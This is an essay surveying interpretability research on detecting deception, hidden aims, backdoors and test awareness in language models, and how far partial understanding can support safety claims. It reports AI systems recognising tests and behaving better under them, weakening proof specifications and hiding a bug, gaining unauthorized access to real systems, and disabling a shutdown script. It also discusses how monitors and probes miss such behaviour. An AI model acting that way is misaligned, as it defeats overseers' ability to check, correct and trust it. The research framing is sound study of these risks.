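The best-known attempt to detect deception from activations is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They trained one version of their probes for Llama 3.3 70B on pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

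Given a random deceptive response and a random honest one, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered this promising but not good enough for a robust defense.

A calculation supports their caution. Suppose a service gives a million responses a day, of which ten are deceptive. The probe would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Reviewers might accept that workload for a high-risk use, but to claim that the model never deceives anyone, they would need a probe that misses no deceptive responses.

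It is also unclear which of the four things the probe detects. A model that follows an instruction to lie knows that its statement is false, but it may not intend to fool anyone. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip company policy forbids it to use, and later has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues question whether the model believes the scenario is real or is playing a dishonest character.

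### When the label says "deception"

Catalogue entries labeled "deception" have done worse than probes. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues had 38 models play a game in which lying helps a player win, and models from every family lied. In public dictionaries for Llama and Gemma models, entries with automatic labels related to deception rarely activated when a model lied, and steering with more than 100 of them didn't prevent the lying. On an insider-trading task, however, patterns across many unlabeled entries separated deceptive responses from compliant ones.

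The activations therefore contained relevant information, but researchers didn't find it through the labels. This is probably because automatic labels come from the passages that activate an entry most. Those are mostly passages about deception, so the entry tracks the concept and not necessarily the act of deceiving. Lying was also part of the game, so even an entry for sincere attempts to mislead might have stayed inactive.

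Steering has also failed on backdoors. Anthropic had reported that simple probes, built from a model's activations on a few general questions, could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from six of these questions and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. A direction that helps detect bad behavior may therefore not control it.

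### Personas behind broad misalignment

The evidence is better for features that control openly harmful behavior. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to features for "misaligned personas", the most influential being a toxic persona. Strengthening these features increases the misbehavior, and suppressing them reduces it. The toxic-persona feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers revealed a problem.

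*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicates this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the original model, then fine-tuned the model on harmful data such as bad medical advice. They ran both versions on the same prompts, subtracted the average activations, and looked for the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary that best matched the difference. The best matches included entries for villains and gaslighting.

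Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

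These experiments make it harder to separate a concept from an intention. A model learns its villain features from ordinary text, before anyone fine-tunes it to misbehave, so a catalogue of a well-behaved model's features includes them too. The same feature may help a model follow a novel and, if strongly active while the model is answering a user, make it act like a villain. A check would have to establish when each feature can become active and how strongly, which an ordinary catalogue doesn't record. These misaligned models also misbehave openly, whereas a model that was hiding its aim might not resemble a storybook villain.

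### Audits for hidden aims

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model was trained on text stating that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

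Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it. This is good evidence that internal access helps, though the design doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data. Since the aim concerned reward models, an auditor who searched a dictionary of features only for deception might well have missed it.

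Later tools reduce the need for access to a model's training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an automated test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

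Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons instead. Neurons chosen without labeled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors such as backdoors. The comparison also suggested that most of the methods they tested for "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, hide the knowledge rather than erase it.

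All of these audits used models that researchers had deliberately altered, which may make the hidden behavior easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations. They could tell what the fine-tuning was about by comparing the model's activations before and after it, using only the first few tokens of random text. An aim that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace, and researchers would have no clean version of the model for comparison.

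### Models that recognize tests

Developers have also found safety-relevant features in models they were about to release. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes features related to fake or suspicious content and to being tested, some of which became more active on safety tests as training progressed. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing that the situation was artificial.

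In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They used other methods to confirm the audit's findings.

A model can recognize a test without being deceptive, but a model with a hidden aim would need this ability in order to behave well only when someone was watching. Features that represent this recognition are therefore among the most useful that interpretability has found, since they give developers a reason to trust good test results less.

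### The shortage of real examples

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that no one has enough trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

Deceptive behavior can be a strategy or a reflex, and the two are hard to tell apart. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, but an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play might be doing either. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining works. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing what its target believes, but the results aren't always clear. In one experiment, a model summarized loan applications and was rewarded for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality.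 The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor or might simply have acquired a habit.

Role-play also complicates tests for deception. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK counts as dishonest, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it usually guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer.

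A model may also be following instructions in an odd way. In an early version of another test, the user asked for a single-letter answer to a virology question and added that the right answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to disclose this.

Prompts can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. After MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief, so its statement was mistaken rather than dishonest.

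They considered several ways around these problems:

- Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception. They would still have to establish what the model believes, and would miss misleading statements that are true unless they asked follow-up questions.
- They could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. A detector trained on such examples might recognize only deception that the model has put into words.
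- They could train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to check whether the model really holds it. This becomes harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Actions can provide better evidence than words, because an agent may do something that contradicts what it says. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, and probes that detect it. Researchers can often confirm cheating from the agent's actions without settling what it believed. But cheating can be a learned habit, so this signal is weaker evidence about long-term aims.

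Even with perfect labels, a detector can work only if deceptive responses have something in common inside the model. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that looks up every answer in a giant table. Some of the answers might be lies, but nothing about how the program retrieves them would distinguish the lies from the rest. More realistically, deception might be tacit, like the chess network's knowledge of how knights move, an example from Lewis Smith's earlier essay. Smith and colleagues think researchers should work out how descriptions in terms of intentions relate to descriptions of algorithms before anyone builds a detector.

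### Interpreting a search for deception

Finding a feature labeled "deception" is weak evidence by itself that a model contains a mechanism for misleading people. It becomes strong evidence if the feature is active when the model misleads someone and inactive when it writes fiction, and if suppressing the feature makes the model honest.

The value of finding nothing depends on how often the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the search never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes:

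| Chance that the search would find a real hidden aim | Probability of a hidden aim after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

Experiments with planted aims can measure how often a search for features finds those aims, but the search may succeed much less often with aims that arise in ordinary training. If an aim has no dedicated feature, as Soares fears, searching for one cannot find it, and the developer should be as worried after the search as before.

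## Software precedents, effort estimates and automation

Enumerative safety also requires that the check be feasible with the available resources. Nobody has completed one for a large network, so there is no record of how much work it takes. But people have completely reverse engineered other complicated systems, and some of them recorded the effort involved.

### Where a network resembles a compiled program

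Olah's 2022 essay compared a network's weights to a compiled program. Olah was somewhat encouraged that reverse engineers can often eventually understand a compiled operating system, which is also huge. Olah still expected networks to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program, and warned against hoping for a standard procedure or a short explanation.

The comparison with software works well for access. Someone who has a network's weights can stop it at any layer, read every activation, change one and run the remaining layers, much as a programmer does with a debugger.

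The analogy between programs and neural networks works less well for memory. Most bytes in a program's memory represent a single thing, partly because this is easier for programmers and partly because hardware handles it efficiently. Activation functions similarly push networks towards one feature per neuron, but some neurons are still polysemantic. Olah thought a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but called the prospect of a program whose memory can't be divided into meaningful variables "terrifying".

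Programs also differ from neural networks in that people wrote them as readable source code. A reverse engineer who guesses that a routine sorts a list is guessing what a programmer meant it to do. Training produces weights without such intentions, so a network may have no readable source to recover.

### A game decompiled in full

Decompiling a program means recovering source code from its machine instructions. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis describes doing this for an entire Nintendo 64 game. The project started in September 2024 and took a little under two years, with help from volunteers and coding agents. Every function now has a version in C that compiles to the same instructions as the original, although a few places need special commands to force the match.

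The match is a strict test that covers the whole game, but Lewis writes that it doesn't mean anyone perfectly understands the source. Many functions still have tool-generated names, many data structures need tidying, and the graphics and audio are mostly unanalyzed blocks of data. The result also applies to one version of one game. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled*, the group that decompiled *Ocarina of Time* had worked on a debug version and still had over a dozen other versions to decompile.

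By this standard, every open model is already decompiled, because the code that runs it is short and readable and anyone can write out each multiplication exactly. Lewis still has to work out what things are for and name them, and for a network that is nearly all of the work.

### A kernel with a proof

The most thorough account of a working program is probably the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core of the system and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single mistake in it can affect everything else. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved that its 8,700 lines of C never do anything the specification doesn't allow. A program called a proof assistant checked every step.

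| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving seL4 itself | 11 |

The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. The team verified about 435 lines of C per person-year of proof work, but expected verifying a similar kernel to take only six person-years now that the tools existed.

Much of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One example is that a reference always points to an object of the right type. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a small change can take a lot of work to verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. Developers often release new versions of language models, and fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network, so keeping a complete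 account of a network up to date could take as much work as producing it.

Testing and early use found 16 defects in seL4's C code, and the proof then found another 144. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, although small ones have turned up in every category of unverified code.

seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on some platforms. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the correctness of the hardware, assembly code and start-up code as assumptions, and adds that the proof of confidentiality doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs are now 1.3 million lines long.

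AI has made software verification much faster. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed with verification in mind. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof, which cover the compiled program and a detailed model of the processor. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a system combining language models with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4.

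### A network has no specification

A proof about software compares the program with a specification, which is a written statement of what the program should do. The specification for seL4 took about four person-months to write, and it is a third as long as the C code when both are in the proof assistant's language. Klein and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't show that the specification describes what users want.

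The final theorem about xv6 is easier to read. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might take their steps and across power failures.

Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a chatbot. "The summary is accurate and doesn't mislead the reader" has no mathematical definition, and developers train networks largely because they can't write down rules for such tasks. Where a specification does exist, as with aircraft collision warnings or finding the largest of four numbers, researchers have proved properties of networks. The people who verified seL4 could also change the kernel when a proof got stuck, and they made hundreds of changes to its design and code. Researchers who can't explain part of a trained network have no simple way to rewrite that part without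 affecting the rest.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Researchers can test methods for understanding systems on a system whose workings they already know exactly. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip from an early Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

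The researchers first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games could still draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. These transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and which ones matter depends on what a game does as it starts. Someone who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

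They also found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the chip's design shows that the ones they examined have no direct connection with brightness. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some components matched the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but these matches revealed little about how the chip works. None of the methods produced the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers in its registers.

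Jonas and Kording's methods have close counterparts in interpretability. Disabling transistors is like ablation, matching their activity to brightness is like describing a neuron from the text that activates it, and the six components are a little like dictionary entries. Jonas and Kording also had a perfect wiring diagram, which let them simulate the chip exactly but did not explain how it worked.

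Still, this is a warning about certain methods and doesn't show that networks are beyond understanding. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while it started three games. They thought disabling transistors would have told them far more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known to expect one. Interpretability researchers can run a network on thousands of sentences that differ by a single word, and can look for algorithms they already know, like the trigonometry in the modular-addition network. But the chip was easier to study in one way, because its designers built it in levels, from transistors to gates to adders. Nobody knows whether language models have levels as clean.

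### The price of describing every neuron

The published configuration of a large open model gives the number of neurons to describe. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and 61 layers. The first layer has an ordinary MLP with 18,432 neurons. Each of the other 60 has 385 experts with 2,048 neurons each. The total is

18,432 + 60 × 385 × 2,048 = 47,327,232 neurons

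If researchers describe strong positive and strong negative activations separately, as Cammarata does, they need about 95 million descriptions. The bill depends on how much work goes into each one. The following figures assume a price of $1 per million tokens and invented but plausible amounts of text:

| Work on each description | Tokens | Cost of 95 million |
|---|---|---|
| Read example passages and write a description | 3,000 | $280,000 |
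| Also predict activations, score and revise | 50,000 | $4.7 million |
| Let an agent run its own experiments | 2 million | $190 million |

Even the last figure is within reach of a leading AI company. A first catalogue of neurons is therefore affordable, and most of the difficulty is in what the sum omits:

- **Attention.** The count includes only MLP neurons, and attention heads need their own descriptions.
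- **Connections.** There are about 1.1 quadrillion pairs of neurons in different layers. Most of these connections are probably negligible, but describing all of them at the cheapest rate in the table would cost over $3 trillion.
- **Interactions.** Effects that need three or more neurons at once are more numerous still.
- **Checking.** A person who spent one minute on each description would need nearly 800 years of full-time work, about 40 times what the seL4 proof took.

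The descriptions would also cover mainly strong activations on text that somebody thought to try.

### Amodei's timeline

Few people have published estimates for the whole job. The researchers who built the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries thought that finding every feature with their methods would take more computation than training the model had. The best-known timeline is for a less ambitious goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called for much faster progress in understanding models. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reports that Amodei used the essay to set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. Amodei also hoped for a kind of "MRI" that would reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power. According to Dataconomy's *Anthropic wil AI tegen 2027 decoderen* (2025), such a tool could take five to ten years,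 while Amodei thought human-level AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

A medical scan can find a tumor without accounting for every cell, so an MRI for models wouldn't have to be a complete catalogue. Anthropic has made progress towards such a scan. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built to put activations into words helped diagnose problems before the model's release. But with 2027 less than a month away, it is hard to say whether the goal is close, because Anthropic can't know that a method detects most problems without knowing how many there are.

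### How a program describes a neuron

OpenAI's catalogue of GPT-2 XL established the basic procedure of proposing descriptions and scoring their predictions. Newer systems also revise the descriptions by writing inputs on which competing ones disagree, running the network on those inputs, and dropping the descriptions that predicted incorrectly.

The entry that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" makes a good example. Suppose an agent considers three descriptions: the word "stop", "stop" after a negative word, and any verb after a negative word. It could test them like this:

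| Test input | "Stop" | "Stop" after a negative | Any verb after a negative | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can't stop | active | active | active | active |
| The bus stop | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Don't go | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |

Only the second description remains. The agent might next try "never stop" and "nobody could stop" to find out what counts as a negative word. Showing the agent more passages that activate the entry would have been less useful, because all three descriptions fit those passages.

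Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automated a loop of this kind and added a second loop that looks for features. In it, an agent writes sets of prompts, and the system links prompts that produce similar activations, then retrieves features that distinguish one group from another.

The research organization Transluce has automated several stages of the work. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to describe neurons and ran it on every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using a small specialized model makes a large catalogue much cheaper to produce. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

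In 2026, Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit of neurons that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". They scored a circuit on whether it preserves this preference when all the other neurons are fixed at their average values, and on whether the preference disappears when the circuit itself is fixed that way. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both. The second score is called completeness, but it covers only one grammatical choice, tested on 40 held-out pairs of sentences per task. A complete account of the model would need equally complete circuits for everything else it does.

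Interpreting a circuit graph can still take a person hours. *ADAG* (2026), also from Transluce, automates this by sorting the circuit's neurons into groups and describing what drives each group and which outputs it promotes. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses these descriptions for human readers. The system has handled questions about state capitals and cases in which a model gives harmful medical advice. It removes a serious bottleneck, but it still explains one chosen behavior at a time.

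### Trusting the AI that writes the account

If AI agents write 95 million descriptions, people will read very few of them. The xv6 project, which had a strict way to catch mistakes, shows what can go wrong. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to prove that one function was correct, it missed a bug, changed the kernel's code and added an assumption that hid the problem. Agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier. Near the end, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving crashes was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long project document, but the researchers didn't find out until they asked whether everything was finished.

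The proof checker rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it, so the researchers didn't have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof. They still had to read the final theorem and its assumptions, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a useless statement.

Descriptions in English have a weaker safeguard. Tests compare a description's predictions with the network's actual activations, so an agent can't make a false prediction look correct. But somebody has to choose the test inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on text about ships and on one particular password, and the description mentions only ships. Tests on ordinary text will confirm the description, whether the agent overlooked the password or left it out on purpose.

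A second AI could check the first one's descriptions, but only if it makes different mistakes. If one description in 1,000 has a serious error, the catalogue contains about 95,000 of them. A checker that catches 90% leaves 9,500. Another equally good checker would leave 950 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's, but still 9,500 if it missed the same errors, as two copies of one model might. Researchers could measure this overlap by planting false descriptions, though a deliberate omission by a capable model might be harder to catch than anything they plant.

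Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because its experiments run entirely on computers and test causes directly. Tan also thinks that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from getting agents to do experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments replicate, and whether its findings generalize. These checks should expose careless work, but they would be less likely to expose the missing password, because the experiments on ships would be well planned and repeatable.

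Even trustworthy agents might not be able to produce a complete account alone. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents were good at proving a clearly stated fact about one function but bad at finding the right abstractions. When verifying the file system, the agents reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory. Agents could probably catalogue a network's neurons now, but somebody would still have to find the concepts that make 95 million entries understandable, and nobody knows what those concepts are for a network.

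## What partial understanding can support

Nobody completely understands how any large language model works, but developers keep releasing new ones and must judge whether each is safe enough. Leading interpretability researchers disagree about how much that judgment depends on complete understanding, and several have explained their positions since December 2025.

### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

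Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 and its readable Python models, wrote in December 2025 that researchers should still aim to understand networks completely. One reason is that a model's behavior often fits several explanations. For example, a model that secretly works against its developers and one that has misread its instructions can give the same answers. Gao compares behavioral tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave the programmer with wrong assumptions for a long time. A debugger can expose many of them at once.

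Gao's other reason is that future models may be very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works, and not only that it has worked so far, has a chance of noticing that it is about to stop working instead of finding out when it fails.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress towards full understanding. Every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, so researchers use weaker tests and try to move on to harder ones. Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as a sign of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while recent circuits for tasks of similar difficulty need about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because the recent circuits come from models trained to be readable.

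Gao hopes the next step will be a fully readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Cammarata describes something similar for images, calling the retrained InceptionV1 the first nontrivial network that feels mostly understood.

The commenter who thinks certainty about one part of a model requires the detail of the whole also told Gao that it's unclear how the ambitious program differs from a practical one if researchers settle for arguments that are only more robust than behavioral tests. This is a good objection to the goal of full understanding, but it doesn't answer Gao's point about future models, because knowing roughly why a method works could still give some warning before it fails.

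### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its goal. They argue that the goal still seems far off, without claiming it is impossible, and that very incomplete understanding has already been useful.

The main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved well partly because it recognized when it was being tested. Its rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction for this recognition from the model's activations. The researchers needed to understand only one thing about the model to find out that the tests were misleading. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work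 on finding cleaner directions.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it measured the wrong thing. It took lower reconstruction error as a sign of progress, though nobody could say how low the error had to be for any particular use. The team learned more by testing its prediction that detectors built from a few entries in an autoencoder's dictionary would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The dictionaries were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

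The team therefore recommends starting from a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that stands in for a goal for future models. It advises researchers to first try methods that take little effort, including reading what the model writes, and to stop after a few weeks if nothing works. Nanda is more pessimistic about the old goal than the essay is. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead."

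One commenter on the essay objected that researchers can seldom say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have done so. Another answered that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if internal methods always have to beat simple behavioral ones on a task, only the work that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

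Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. This is reasonable advice for one more researcher choosing a project, though it would be bad if everyone took it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained a similar shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had done more than any other to pursue full decomposition. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

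Developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Developers therefore need monitors that read activations. They also need to explain past misbehavior, since models have broken into real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions.

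These are good reasons to change priorities now, but they don't show that full decomposition would fail. Gao's concern also applies to the new monitors. If researchers don't know why a monitor works on one model, they have to test it again on the next, and the tests become harder to trust as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

### How much coverage each claim needs

The three positions conflict less than they seem, because safety claims differ in how much of a model someone has to understand to support them. An existence claim requires the least understanding, since one verified example is enough. For example, a developer might say that "unlearning" has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. In some of the public models that Shone and Dunlap examined, the forgetting appeared to work through a mechanism like a backdoor. If disabling such a mechanism makes the model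 answer correctly again, the knowledge was still there, and showing this doesn't require understanding the rest of the network.

To explain what caused an incident, an investigator has to find the mechanism or circumstance that produced it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. To explain one of those runs, an investigator would need to know what the model thought it was attacking and what led it to continue, but would not need to understand unrelated parts of the model, such as its knowledge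 of Korean grammar.

Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which investigators found the cause of a model's behavior without analyzing its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of math problems when it learned that its machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This is good evidence that confusion caused the behavior in that setting, but it doesn't show what Gemini would do if it had a stronger reason to stay on.

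Researchers can use a probe as a monitor without knowing everything it responds to, as long as they have measured how often it is wrong on inputs like those it will encounter. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes work that combined probes with separate classifiers to catch misuse, which reduced both the error rate and the cost. A cheap probe can save money by screening every response and sending only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the probe costs 1% as much as the classifier and passes on 5% of responses, the total is 6% of the cost of running the classifier on every response.

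The error rate applies only to the kind of behavior the researchers measured. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a lie detector that responds to phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception altogether.

A universal claim needs full coverage or a bound on whatever is not covered. Even a claim about a finite set of records can be hard to get right, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluation group METR, it found more tests with internet access, and a fourth incident among them.

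Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much stronger evidence, but Claude did not review the other 98%, so the search would have missed any incident that left none of those signs.

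Random checks would provide only a weak bound on that remainder. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, but that would still allow about 470,000 transcripts with incidents. Claims about a model's future behavior are even harder to support, because there are no transcripts to check yet.

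### Adding an internal check to a behavioral test

Developers can combine several imperfect checks, and the benefit depends on whether they fail on the same models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. A behavioral test misses 30% of models with such an aim, an internal check misses 40%, and neither raises false alarms. If a model passes the behavioral test, the probability that it has a hidden aim is

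(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 3.2%

If the checks fail independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of models with hidden aims. A model that passes both then has a 1.3% chance of having one. But this assumes that the internal check still misses only 40% of the models that have fooled the behavioral test, and the real figure could be very different:

| Of the models that fool the behavioral test, share that also fool the internal check | Share of hidden aims that both miss | Probability of a hidden aim after passing both |
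|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 40% (independent failures) | 12% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 3.2% |

The internal check finds 60% of hidden aims in every row. In the last row it adds nothing, because the behavioral test has already found all the aims that the internal check finds.

Both checks can easily fail in the same cases. If researchers run them on the same prompts, both will miss an aim that those prompts never activate. And if researchers pick a probe's training examples by reading a model's answers and deciding which are deceptive, the probe may learn only the kinds of deception that people can already spot.

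The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer to the top row. The behavioral tests had failed because the model recognized them as tests, and the internal method intervened on that recognition. Internal checks are most valuable when researchers design them around a known weakness in the behavioral tests.

To estimate how often the internal check misses the same models as the behavioral tests, researchers could train models with planted aims, keep those that pass the behavioral tests, and count how many the internal check catches. They would need many such models, because even if the check caught ten out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

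False alarms make the choice harder. If each check independently flags 5% of harmless models, a developer who acts on either alarm will wrongly flag nearly 10% of them. Requiring both alarms reduces this to 0.25%, but the developer then catches only 42% of models with hidden aims, fewer than either check would catch alone.

### Interpretability in a safety case

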